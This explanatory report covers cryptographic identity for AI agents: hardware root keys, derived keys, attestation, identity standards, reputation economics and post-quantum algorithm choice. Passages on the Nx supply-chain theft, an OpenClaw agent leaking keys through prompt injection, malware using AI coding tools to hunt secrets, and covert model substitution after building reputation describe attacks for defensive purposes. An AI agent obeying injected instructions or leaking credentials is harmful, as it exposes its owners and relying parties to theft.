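# Cryptographic identity for AI agents: root keys in hardware, derived keys and attestation

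## How a key can identify an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to take actions through tools and online services, such as sending email, paying invoices or publishing code. These services need to know which agent is calling and who is responsible for it. A person can show a passport or a face, but anyone who has an agent's files can run another copy of it. One way to identify an agent is to tie it to a cryptographic key, a long secret number whose holder can prove possession without revealing it. In fuller versions, a main key sits inside tamper-resistant hardware, separate keys for separate uses depend on it, and outside parties sign statements about who or what controls the keys.

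A manufacturing company might run a purchasing agent that pays suppliers through the company's bank, emails them, and publishes small software packages that they install to send in their price lists. A thief with the agent's credentials could steal money through the bank, read confidential negotiations in the email, or compromise suppliers' machines through the packages. The bank, the mail server and the package registry are relying parties, meaning services that decide what to allow based on the requester's identity.

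### Keys, signatures and certificates

Keys of this kind come in pairs. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. In the widely used elliptic-curve systems, the private key is a random number x, and the public key is P = xG, where G is a fixed point on a curve and xG is the sum of x copies of G. A computer can calculate P from x almost instantly, but calculating x from P is hard, and the system's security depends on it staying hard.

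Signatures also need a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for the common function SHA-256). Changing one character of the data gives an unrelated hash, and finding two files with the same hash is impractical, so a hash can serve as a fingerprint of the data. The term "measurement" refers to a hash of the software or configuration that a machine has loaded.

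To sign a message m with a Schnorr signature, one standard type, the holder of x picks a fresh random number r and computes R = rG. The holder then hashes R, P and m together to get a number e, computes s = r + ex modulo the number of distinct points that G generates, and sends the pair (R, s) as the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that sG = R + eP, which holds because sG = (r + ex)G = rG + e(xG). Someone without x has no practical way to find an s that satisfies this equation. Because e depends on the message, a signature on a payment of €100 fails on a payment of €1,000.

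Challenge and response prevents an eavesdropper from copying a signed message and using it again. The bank sends the purchasing agent a random number that it has never used before, the agent's side signs that number together with the bank's address, and the bank checks the result against the public key it has on file. An old answer fails because the number has changed, and one collected by a fraudulent site fails because it contains the wrong address. Passkeys, which many people now use in place of passwords, rely on this exchange. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) explains that the browser supplies the address, so a user fooled by a fake site still cannot sign in there by mistake. However, passkeys require a human gesture at every use, so a program working alone cannot use them.

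So far the bank knows only that the other side controls a certain private key. A certificate connects the key to a name. It contains the public key, its owner's name, an expiry date, and an issuer's signature over all three. If the bank already trusts the issuer, it can accept a key it has never seen before. Issuers can also certify other issuers, which produces a chain of trust. For example, a certificate authority certifies the company's issuing key, and the company uses that key to certify the purchasing agent. The bank checks each signature in turn until it reaches a public key it already holds. A careless issuer anywhere in the chain can issue a valid certificate with a false name.

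An agent's root key is the private key or secret seed used to derive or certify the agent's other keys. This differs from the web, where "root" usually means the certificate authority at the top of a chain. A key that an agent generates for itself carries no name, so a certificate from an outside issuer has to link the root key to a company's name.

### Hardware that holds keys

If a private key is stored in an ordinary file, anyone who copies the file can sign as the agent from anywhere. Three kinds of hardware protect against this.

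A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that creates and uses keys without releasing them. Software sends it a message and a reference to a key, and the HSM returns a signature. HSMs range from small plug-in devices to rack-mounted appliances, and cloud companies rent them out.

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip in a computer. It holds keys and records measurements of the software the machine started, so it can sign a report about either.

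A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates running code and data from the rest of the machine and from whoever operates it. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do this for a whole virtual machine. With either one, a company could run its agent on a rented server without exposing the agent's memory to the cloud provider.

### What agents use today

Most agents have none of this. They authenticate with bearer secrets, such as passwords and API keys (strings of characters that a program sends with its requests to an online service), which work for anyone who holds a copy. An agent with a signing key can send signatures without sending the key, but an agent with a bearer secret has to send the secret itself, and every system that handles the request could keep a copy.

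The reason is mostly speed. *Back to the Future*, a 27 August post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on public comments the agency collected in 2026. Giving an agent a long-lived API key is often the quickest way to get a prototype working. People also commonly hand over their own passwords or run the agent under their own user account, so the service cannot tell the agent from the person. Keys also end up unprotected in configuration files and logs. NIST says that static API keys and bearer tokens "do not prove identity", although a long-lived token may limit what its holder can do.

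People have mishandled passwords for decades, and agents add their own problems. Ganesan points out that an agent reads untrusted text, which can contain instructions that the model then follows, an attack called prompt injection. An agent also starts other programs that its own safeguards don't cover, and it acts faster than anyone can check.

The best-documented theft took place in August 2025 and began with Nx, a software build tool with about six million weekly installations. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity* gives the Nx team's account. An attacker submitted a proposed code change whose title contained shell commands, and an automated check on the project's GitHub pages ran those commands with the project's permissions. The attacker used those permissions to replace a script in the release process. The altered script sent out the token Nx used to publish to npm, the main registry for JavaScript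 packages. The attacker then used the token to publish malicious versions, which stayed available for four hours. These versions searched each machine they were installed on for credentials and posted what they found in public repositories under the victim's GitHub account.

The usual figure for the damage is 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developer machines. It comes from GitGuardian (2025), which sells tools for detecting leaked secrets and promoted one of them in the same post. "Machines" is a loose description, because the 1,079 is a count of leak repositories that contained at least one secret, and some victims had several repositories after running the malware more than once. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* separately counted over 1,700 users with leaked secrets and over 2,000 distinct verified secrets. Wiz sells cloud security and also has a commercial interest, but the two companies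 agree on the scale.

GitHub took down the leak repositories quickly, but Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens, which are bearer secrets, were still valid more than 24 hours later. Attackers used such tokens to make victims' private repositories public, over 6,700 of them by Wiz's count and 10,767 by GitGuardian's. GitGuardian found 82,901 further secrets in those repositories, 11,168 of them valid. The share of leaked GitHub tokens that were still valid fell to about 5% only after GitHub revoked tokens in bulk.

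The malware also tried to use AI coding tools on the victims' machines to search for secrets. According to Wiz, this worked in under a quarter of cases and yielded fewer than 100 valid secrets. The malware got most of what it stole by reading tokens and environment variables accessible to any program on the machine.

The malicious Nx releases lacked the signed record of origin that genuine releases carried. That is how the Nx team recognised them, but npm still let users install them. A signature protects users only if the relying party rejects anything unsigned. Strumpflohner reports that Nx then replaced its stored publishing token with an arrangement in which npm accepts releases from the project's own build pipeline after a person has approved them. This fixed that particular weakness without giving every developer a hardware key.

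A later case, in January and February 2026, involved an agent directly. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes how OpenClaw, a widely deployed framework for running agents, lost private keys in under five minutes after an email with injected instructions reached the agent. The paper relays the incident from other reports, and Sambrook and Sovio, who argue for hardware keystores, work in a hardware security laboratory at Huawei. Their technical reasoning does not depend on the incident, however. Any tool the agent can call can read a key stored in a plain file. A software vault keeps the key out of the file but copies it into the server's memory when needed, and an isolated container holds it in memory while it runs. In all three arrangements, software can read the raw key at some point. How much that matters depends on how long the key stays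 useful, and a credential that expires in minutes is much less useful to an attacker than the Nx token was.

The evidence on how common these practices are is weaker. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. It also cites an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, such as service accounts and API keys, that found 144 for every human identity. These figures are second-hand, and the review draws partly on industry reports and vendors' whitepapers, whose publishers often sell identity products. Ganesan cites a more concrete measurement, also second-hand, of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Of these, 88% required credentials, 53% relied on static keys or personal tokens,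 and only 8.5% used OAuth, the established standard for granting a program limited access to an account. These servers are not a sample of what large companies run, so the two sets of percentages measure different things, but both are consistent with the practices that commenters described to NIST.

### The scheme in outline

To identify the purchasing agent with keys, the company might first have an HSM or a TPM create a root key, whose private half never leaves the device. It would use the root key to derive or certify three domain keys, each limited to one area: payments, supplier email or code publishing. The company would then sign a mandate for each domain key, stating what the key may do and until when. The payments mandate might allow transfers of up to €5,000 to approved suppliers until the end of the quarter.

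The hardware uses a key inside the device to sign a statement, called a hardware attestation, about where a key is stored or what software is running. Validators, which are separate from the company and its agent, may check further claims, such as whether the company exists and operates this agent, and sign what they find.

When the agent requests payment of an invoice, the bank sends a challenge, and the agent uses its payments key to sign the challenge and the payment details. The bank checks the signature, the chain of certificates, the mandate and any attestations it requires before deciding whether to approve the payment. If someone steals the agent's email credentials, the bank is unaffected, and the company can replace the email key without changing the agent's identity.

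Ganesan has designed a system along these lines but has not yet fully built it. A separate program holds the keys where the model cannot access them, with one key for each combination of agent and service. Existing services could keep using the tokens they already use. After the agent proves possession of its key, the service can issue a short-lived token bound to that key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

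The arrangement can support four separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What the relying party checks | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This key signed this message | The signature fits the public key | Someone copied the key, or tricked the agent into using it |
| The key sits in hardware | A hardware attestation that chains back to the device's maker | Hostile software is sending the device its requests |
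| This software is running | A signed measurement that matches an expected hash | The software has a flaw, or the model makes a bad decision |
| This party answers for the agent | A certificate or mandate that the party signed | The party is a shell company, or the mandate does not cover the action |

A relying party that has evidence for one claim should not assume the others. For example, a fraudster can buy a computer with a genuine TPM, and a reputable company can sign a mandate for a key stored in a text file. The purchasing agent's mail server may need only a valid signature, while the bank would want to know that the key is in hardware and which company will reimburse a wrongful payment. The package registry most needs to know which software built the package.

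A credential that identifies an agent cannot guarantee how it will behave because, as Otsuka and colleagues note, the same model can produce different outputs from the same input. Keeping the key in hardware also doesn't ensure that the agent signs only what it should, since injected text can lead it to misuse a key that nobody has stolen.

### Who is asking for agent identities

NIST runs the main official project in the United States through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds demonstration systems from commercial products. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) set out a concept for the project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* and asked for comments. They asked several questions central to the scheme above, including whether an agent's identity should be tied to specific hardware, whether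 it should last or expire with the task, and how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys. The standards they list for possible use include OAuth and SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running programs.

The concept paper limits the first phase to agents inside an enterprise and excludes external agents from untrusted sources from it. In the purchasing agent example, this scope covers the company's control over its own software. It does not cover a supplier who receives an order from an unfamiliar agent, although the supplier needs outside attestation more than the company does.

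The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has published a summary of the comments on the project's resource hub, and its August post discusses several of the practices that commenters raised. In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. Booth (2026) added *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* to the series of posts on 27 October. As of mid-November, NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the status as "Soliciting Comments", now on a rolling basis. (The page uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the February paper had "AI".) According to the page, even a draft project description is yet to come, so the practice guide that the concept paper names as the final product is some way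 off.

US intelligence agencies want something similar for their own use. In August 2026 Doug Cossa, the US intelligence community's chief information officer, told a defence conference that agencies could manage AI agents only "if we start with a common identity system", and that the government did not yet have one. His office planned to begin pilots that fall, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), which relays a report by Breaking Defense and overstates Cossa's position in its headline.

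Industry groups have made the same case. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, responded in March to a separate NIST request for information on agent security, calling identity a "critical and underexamined" part of the problem. In April the Coalition for Secure AI (2026) proposed giving each agent a short-lived, unique identity bound to verifiable claims, such as the signature of its current code and model, and checking those claims at every critical operation. Short-lived identities fit a little awkwardly with a root key that lasts for years, but a designer can keep the root key and use it to certify keys that last for a single task. NIST describes the work on consumers' agents, as opposed to companies', as early. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, is looking at authenticators for agents that would be bound to a user's identity.

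The subject also came up repeatedly at IETF 127, a meeting in San Francisco of the body that writes the internet's technical standards. Flanagan (2026) reflects on those sessions in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* and asks why anyone wants to identify agents and what doing so means for the people they act for. Designers soon have to decide what they are identifying, because a certificate has to name something. For the purchasing agent, that could be the company, the employee who set the agent up, the model, or the particular copy now running.

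## Deciding what the identity refers to

The identity of the company's purchasing agent could refer to the model, the program set up around it, the running copy or the permission to spend money. The choice hardly matters while the company runs a single, unchanging agent, but it starts to matter when the company changes one of these parts and keeps the rest, or runs the same program twice.

### Four meanings of an agent's identity

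Otsuka and colleagues separate these meanings and warn that mixing them up leads to solutions that don't fit the problem. The first four columns below follow their scheme, and the last column adds what happens when someone makes a copy.

| Type | What it refers to | Typical record | How long it lasts | What a copy shares with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights, their architecture and training history | Model card, hash of the weights | Until retraining | Everything |
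| Agent | A configured deployment, with its instructions, persona and tools | Agent card, hash of the system prompt | A session or task | The whole configuration, plus any credentials stored with it |
| Workload | One running process or container | SPIFFE certificate or token | Short-lived | Nothing, if the issuer gives each process its own key |
| Delegated | Permission from a person or organisation | OAuth token or mandate | As long as the grant | The permission, if the copy can use the same token or key |

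Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. If identity is based on weights, two businesses that use the same weights have the same model, even if one uses it to buy steel and the other to answer customers. The usual document at this level is a model card, in which a developer describes the training data, intended use and test results. A model card gives a relying party no way to check that the running model is the one described.

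Most identity-related weaknesses arise in the agent's configuration. This includes the system prompt, which gives the model its standing instructions before any other input, and sometimes a file of lasting goals and values, such as SOUL.md in the OpenClaw framework. If the identity refers to the configuration, anyone who copies the configuration folder has copied the agent. An attacker can also inject instructions or steal credentials without altering the model.

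A workload credential shows which process is on the other end of a connection. Delegated identity works differently, because any model, agent or workload can carry a grant of permission. Each time one agent passes a task to another, it should narrow the permission, so that a helper program cannot end up with more authority than the person at the start of the chain granted.

Otsuka and colleagues conclude that enforcing the uniqueness of a running agent requires binding it to hardware. An HSM can ensure that only one device holds a key, but this doesn't make the agent unique, because two copies of the agent on the same server can both send requests to that device.

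### Three changes to the purchasing agent

Suppose that in one quarter the company upgrades the model, edits the system prompt, and starts a second copy of the agent to clear a backlog of invoices.

| | New model | Edited prompt | Second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Changes | Same | Same |
| Hash of the prompt and tool list | Same | Changes | Same |
| Credential of the running process | New after the restart | New after the restart | A separate one, with its own key |
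| Name that the bank and suppliers know | Should stay | Should stay | Should stay, and cover both copies |
| Mandate | Should stay, unless it specifies a model | Should stay, unless the duties change | Should stay, with one limit for both copies |

A bank that identified the agent by its model's weights would no longer recognize it after a model upgrade. Even before the upgrade, the bank could not tell the company from other customers using the same model. If the company rents the model through an online service, it cannot compute a hash of the weights and has to rely on the provider's version label.

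Keeping the name through an upgrade has a drawback, because the agent's good record belongs partly to the old model. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, describe an attacker who registers a valid identifier, builds up a reputation and then secretly switches to a malicious model. They propose recording a hash of the model separately from the agent's cryptographic identifier, and comparing the agent's behaviour over time with what the declared model should do. The behaviour comparison is less reliable, because an agent's behaviour varies even without a change of model, and a legitimate upgrade alters it too. More simply, the bank could require a signed notice of each model change and decide whether to lower the agent's limits for a while.

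A hash of the prompt is a poor name for an agent. Correcting a comma changes the hash, so a scheme that used it as the name would create a new agent with every edit. A supplier's email, meanwhile, can change what the agent does without changing the hash. The hash is still useful as a record of which version was running. The mandate also has to stay independent of the prompt. If an employee writes in the prompt that the agent may spend €20,000, but the mandate allows transfers of up to €5,000, the bank should enforce the €5,000 limit.

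The second copy has the same weights, prompt and permission as the first. If both copies use the payments key directly, the bank cannot tell which one sent a request. If the mandate also caps total spending at €50,000 a month, two copies that keep separate tallies could spend €100,000 between them. They could also both pay the same invoice. The company therefore needs a separate credential for each process, so that its logs show which copy acted. It also needs a single tally for both copies, kept by the bank or by the component that signs payments.

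### Choosing an identifier

The lasting name can take several forms, which differ in who creates the name and whether it stays the same when the key changes.

The simplest identifier is a hash of the root public key. Anyone who receives the public key can recompute the hash, so no registrar is needed, and nobody can use the identifier as their own without the private key. But the hash contains no information about the company, and replacing the root key changes the identifier. One person can also generate thousands of these identifiers in seconds.

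A SPIFFE name has the form `spiffe://trust-domain/path`, where the trust domain is the area that one issuer controls. The company might run its own trust domain and put "purchasing" in the path. Its issuer checks each process and gives it a certificate linking a fresh key to the name, so the keys can change every hour while the name stays the same. The company can also choose whether the path names the whole service or each copy. Outside the trust domain, the supplier can rely on the name only as far as it trusts the company's issuer. Ramil and colleagues add that SPIFFE establishes which node or container is running, but not which model weights are running.

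A decentralized identifier, or DID, is a standard type of address from the World Wide Web Consortium that leads to a document listing its owner's public keys and points of contact. Ramil and colleagues favour self-certifying DIDs, which the owner generates from a public key, because agents fork, multiply and retire at machine speed across platforms that don't trust each other and share no registrar. This is a good argument against a central registrar but a weaker one for uniqueness, because a self-certifying DID is unique to a key, and a fork that can use the key has the same DID. Their own threat model includes attackers who can register valid DIDs and copy models at negligible cost. Some DIDs encode the key directly and so cannot outlast it, while others lead to a document that the owner can update with a new key.

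A registry can instead give each agent a number and record who controls it. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, does this with a token linked to a description of the agent. The number can stay the same when the controlling key changes or the owner sells the token. After such a sale, the buyer acquires a reputation that someone else earned.

The company can combine these identifiers. For example, it can use a SPIFFE name internally and a DID with suppliers, and certify both with its root key. All four identifiers stay the same if the company replaces the model behind them.

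### Deriving the weights from the key

Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, closes this gap for a very small neural network by computing its weights from the agent's private key. The network has 5 inputs, 16 internal units and 5 outputs, which makes 416 weights. A standard function called HKDF expands the 32-byte private key, sk, into 1,664 pseudorandom bytes, four for each weight:

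W = HKDF(sk, label)

The same key always gives the same weights W, and a different key gives unrelated ones.

To register the agent, its host computer publishes the public key P, the hash of the weights C = H(W), and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that one secret key produced both P and C, without revealing the key. A program on a test version of the Solana blockchain checks the proof and stores P and C.

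The network then runs in steps, and at step t it combines an input with its previous state h(t−1) to produce a new state h(t) and an output. The host proves that the weights it used have a certain hash, that it started from the state whose hash it published at the previous step, and that it applied the network's formula correctly. It also signs the hash of the new state with sk. The blockchain program accepts the step only if the proof and signature are valid, the hash of the weights equals C, and the starting state matches the last one on record. The host doesn't need to derive the weights again in each step's proof, because the registration proof already linked C to the key.

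Suzuki ran one agent for 2.36 days, with two host-side interruptions and no rejected steps. When Suzuki substituted other weights, the blockchain program rejected the step. Agents with different keys diverged in their internal states, while a control with the same key did not diverge at all.

These results support only the claim that each accepted step came from the registered weights. They don't show that the network does anything useful or safe, or that its inputs are true. The agent's identity also depends entirely on one secret, sk. Anyone who copies sk can rebuild the agent and act as it, and the scheme gives the rightful owner no way to move the identity to a new key.

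The method does not work for a large pretrained model, because that model's weights come from training on data, whereas HKDF produces weights that look random. Suzuki's network is never trained, so an operator who wants a particular behaviour can only try one key after another. A 256-bit key can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ sets of weights. A model with a billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible sets, so almost certainly no key generates a given trained model. Training the weights after deriving them would break the equation. Suzuki leaves provable weight updates to future work and places networks on the scale of transformers, the design behind today's language models, outside the paper's scope. Sharing a model among customers is also an obstacle, since its weights cannot depend on each customer's key. The company could still sign a certificate that lists a trained model's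 hash beside the agent's key, but it would need hardware attestation to show that this model is the one running.

For agents built on language models, Suzuki suggests signing the growing record of prompts and memory instead. The identity would then continue even if a different model produced each response.

### Short-lived workloads or one lasting identity

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) uses a similar idea to define an agent as its identity, its memory and its own versioned code. The model, the server and the harness (the program that passes text and tool results to and from the model) are treated as replaceable parts, because a user might move a personal assistant from a laptop to a server, replace its model, and still regard it as the same agent. On this view, a model upgrade is a migration, and a new chat session does not create a new agent. The owner still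 has to specify what must stay continuous and who may authorise a successor.

Several other proposals also treat the agent as distinct from a running process. *SoulAuth* (2026) surveys some of them, including long-lived DIDs and a scheme of agent:// names that stay the same when an agent moves between providers. The main objection, from Otsuka and colleagues, is that agents by default have no memory from one session to the next, so the name may not refer to anything that lasts. Zhao and Zhao's answer is to write identity, memory and unfinished work to permanent storage, which means the developer has to build continuity.

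An agent can also keep its name while its character changes. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) introduces a benchmark that holds an agent's declared identity fixed and varies the model, to test whether the agent still behaves as declared. Each run starts with fresh private state, so the benchmark cannot show whether an agent with years of memory would keep its character through a real model change. It also leaves out cryptographic identity, so it does not address whether two runs belong to the same party.

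The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has taken up a more conventional approach. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a workload that repeatedly calls a language model and tools. The model is therefore outside the agent, as another service the agent logs in to. The paper calls its overall framework an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). Every agent must have exactly one identifier, in a format from the IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE). A SPIFFE name qualifies. The agent's credentials must have an expiry date and should be short-lived. Before issuing or renewing one, the issuer can check the agent's software, configuration and machine. The language model must never have access to the credentials, so injected text cannot make it disclose them. Hardware protection for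 the keys is optional.

Lombardo's reasoning in *Assembly Required* is that most agent instances run for seconds or minutes, companies already know how to issue credentials to short-lived software, and new proposals for agent identity kept reinventing existing parts. Lombardo reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake already accept workload credentials in place of static API keys, which is decent evidence that the approach works with real services. Employees of AWS, Okta, OpenAI and three other technology companies wrote the AIMS draft, and some of these companies sell the identity systems it would reuse. Their commercial interest doesn't weaken the technical case for short credential lifetimes, which also spare the issuer much of the work of revoking stolen credentials.

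The WIMSE group has adopted the document since Lombardo described it as a personal draft, and its name has changed. The IETF's record for Kasselman and colleagues' draft, last updated on 9 September 2026, lists draft-ietf-wimse-aims as the replacement for draft-klrc-aiagent-auth. Adoption makes it the group's working document, but it is still far from being an approved standard. Ni and Liu's *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (2026), a separate draft from Huawei, also proposes independent identities for agents under the WIMSE framework, but its text gave an expiry date of 1 September.

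Kasselman and colleagues, like Zhao and Zhao, want a lasting identifier, one that stays stable for as long as the workload identity exists. Such an identifier can still use keys that expire every hour. The two proposals disagree about who controls the name. In AIMS it belongs to a trust domain, and the company that runs the domain can retire an agent by no longer renewing its credentials. Zhao and Zhao want the agent to keep its identity when it moves to another machine or provider. AIMS suits the purchasing agent well, because the company doesn't want it to take its name elsewhere. Zhao and Zhao's approach is better suited to a personal assistant that someone keeps for ten years, through several providers.

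### What a lasting identity is worth

The economic argument for persistence is that an agent with a reputation to lose has a reason to behave. Suppose an agent's owner earns a profit of 10 per period and has a discount factor of 0.9, meaning that money one period from now is worth 90% as much as money today. The future profit is worth

9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + … = 10 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90

If the owner could gain an extra 50 by cheating once but would lose future business worth 90, cheating would lose money overall. But if the owner can buy a new identity for 2 and customers trust it immediately, business continues as before and the penalty for cheating falls from 90 to 2.

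Customers can restore the deterrent by making all newcomers, including honest ones, wait before they earn anything. If a new identity earned nothing for its first eight periods, starting over would cost about 51 in lost profit, just more than the gain of 50. A seven-period wait would cost about 47, which is too little.

In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) study this problem with a reputation that grows over time. An agent has a score F and a maturity M, which measures how much evidence supports the score. Both run from 0 to 1 and determine the volume of business v(F, M) that customers entrust to the agent. An honest agent earns a fee f on each unit of volume and pays for the quality of its work. A dishonest agent takes a share θ of the current volume, pays a re-entry cost, and continues with a damaged reputation or a new identity.

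The gain from cheating in this model grows as customers entrust the agent with more, unlike the fixed 50 above, so a better reputation can make cheating more tempting. When reputation changes very slowly and the agent posts no deposit, one more unit of volume is worth θ to a cheat and f / (1 − β) to an honest agent, where θ is the share that can be stolen, f is the fee and β is the discount factor. Temptation rises with reputation if θ is larger. Gatta and colleagues use a fee of 6% and a stealable share of 70% in most of their simulations. The honest value is then 0.6 when β = 0.9, so temptation rises with reputation, but 1.2 when β = 0.95, so temptation falls. They tie β to how often clients arrive, which suggests that reputation restrains a busy agent better than one that handles a few large deals.

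In their comparison, forcing a cheat to start again from almost nothing generally deterred cheating better than letting it continue under the old name, which complicates the case for persistence. Keeping the old name was a weaker deterrent because a slow-moving score falls too little after misconduct. If each new rating counts for a tenth of the score, a single rating of zero lowers a score of 0.9 only to 0.81. A permanent identifier is therefore not enough. Customers also have to disregard an agent's earlier record after a serious fraud, and give new identities little trust at first.

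A deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats is another deterrent. In the model, it reduces the gain from cheating but ties up money that an honest agent could use elsewhere. If that cost is high, a larger deposit can make cheating more tempting for an agent with a lot of business, although in the slow-reputation limit it never makes cheating the more profitable choice where honesty was before. Larger deposits also lead honest agents to spend less on quality.

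These results are theoretical, and Gatta and colleagues chose their parameters to illustrate the model rather than estimating them from a market. The model also assumes a decision-maker who weighs future profits, which describes an agent's owner better than a language model following instructions in a malicious email. Reputation can discourage the owner from committing fraud and encourage investment in security, but it does not stop an injected instruction from working.

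Gatta and colleagues distinguish a protocol identity, such as a number in the ERC-8004 registry, from an economic identity, meaning the accountable party behind it. The deterrent depends on the economic identity. The purchasing agent's owner is a company that a supplier can sue, and the company cannot replace its bank history and customers as easily as it can replace a key. The agent's name can be long-lived or short-lived, as long as a certificate or mandate links it to the company. If an agent has no known owner, a bank or supplier can judge it only by its own record, and so has good reason to start it on small transactions or ask for a deposit.

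## Creating the root key and keeping it in hardware

The certificates that connect the purchasing agent to its company all depend on the root key. Anyone who obtains that key can certify a fake purchasing agent that the bank cannot tell from the real one. The company therefore creates the key in a planned session, which certificate authorities call a key ceremony:

1. Choose an algorithm and a device that supports it.
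2. Reset the device, check its firmware version, and have it generate the key pair from its own random number generator.
3. Export the public key and hash it. Each witness compares the hash with the written record and signs the record, so nobody can quietly substitute another public key later.
4. Set the usage rules. The root should sign certificates and nothing else, and only when two people have logged in.
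5. Make an encrypted backup and test it on a second device.
6. Disconnect the device and lock it in a safe, if the company can manage without it from day to day.

A device can also import an existing key and then prevent it from being exported. But a copy may remain at the key's source. Sambrook and Sovio note that the strongest guarantee covers only keys generated on the device.

### Why an offline root needs an online helper

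A root key in a safe isn't available whenever a new copy of the agent needs a certificate, so the company uses it to certify an intermediate key. This key is valid for perhaps a year, is kept in an online device, and signs the everyday certificates. *Enterprise PKI and Certificate Management Strategy*, a guide for large companies, recommends three tiers, with a policy authority between the root and the keys that issue certificates, but two tiers are enough for one purchasing agent.

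If an attacker takes over the server that uses the intermediate key, the company can revoke that key, take the root out of the safe and certify a new intermediate key. The bank still trusts the same root. Until someone notices the attack, though, the attacker can issue certificates that look genuine, so the company should limit what the intermediate key may certify when it signs that key with the root. The company also has to remember to take the root out and renew the intermediate certificate before it expires.

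### Choosing an algorithm in late 2026

Hardware stops people from copying a private key, but it doesn't protect against someone who can calculate that key from the public one. That risk has grown over the past few months.

RSA, the oldest widely used signature system, relies on the difficulty of factoring a large public number into two secret primes. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the factors of an 896-bit challenge number, found with Anthropic's Claude on 19 September. The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). Weis warned that 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with data-centre GPU fleets, as reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). In November, Google DeepMind's agents made attacks on 1024-bit keys even cheaper, but *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys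 Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) describes keys of 2048 bits or more as still secure.

In early December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies have not published the methods or named the algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public, but they are moving their own systems by mid-2027 to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. They say the new post-quantum standards do not share these weaknesses.

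Outsiders disagree about which algorithms are at risk. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) describes a narrower reading by the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda. Because the US National Security Agency's advisory of 2 December still allows RSA and the 384-bit curve P-384 for root keys, Valsorda infers that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. Hurst is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3072 bits. On either reading, a 256-bit curve is a poor choice for a new root key that should last ten years.

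The official timetable supports the same choice. NIST published its final transition plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), in October. According to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), the plan deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at all approved key sizes after 2030. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) adds that federal agencies have a 2031 milestone for signatures and that NIST will disallow the old algorithms after 2035. A ten-year RSA root created today would last beyond 2035.

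The main post-quantum signatures are much larger than a typical elliptic-curve signature, which is 64 bytes. The sizes below are from *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026).

| Algorithm | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Security rests on | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA | 1,312–2,592 | 2,420–4,627 | Structured lattices | Newer mathematics; needs careful protection against side channels |
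| FN-DSA | 897–1,793 | 666–1,280 | Structured lattices | Needs floating-point hardware; no final standard yet |
| SLH-DSA | 32–64 | 7,856–49,856 | Hash functions | Very large signatures and slow signing |
| XMSS and LMS | 32–64 | 2,500–12,000 | Hash functions | The signer must never reuse a one-time component |

SLH-DSA suits an offline root. The root signs only a few certificates a year, so slow signing hardly matters, and the bank can store the root's large signature instead of fetching it for every payment. D'Onghia and Lioy prefer hash-based signatures for keys that must last, because cryptographers have studied hash functions for longer than lattices. XMSS and LMS have smaller signatures but are awkward to back up. Each signature uses up part of the key, and a device restored from an old backup could use the same part again, which would let an attacker forge signatures.

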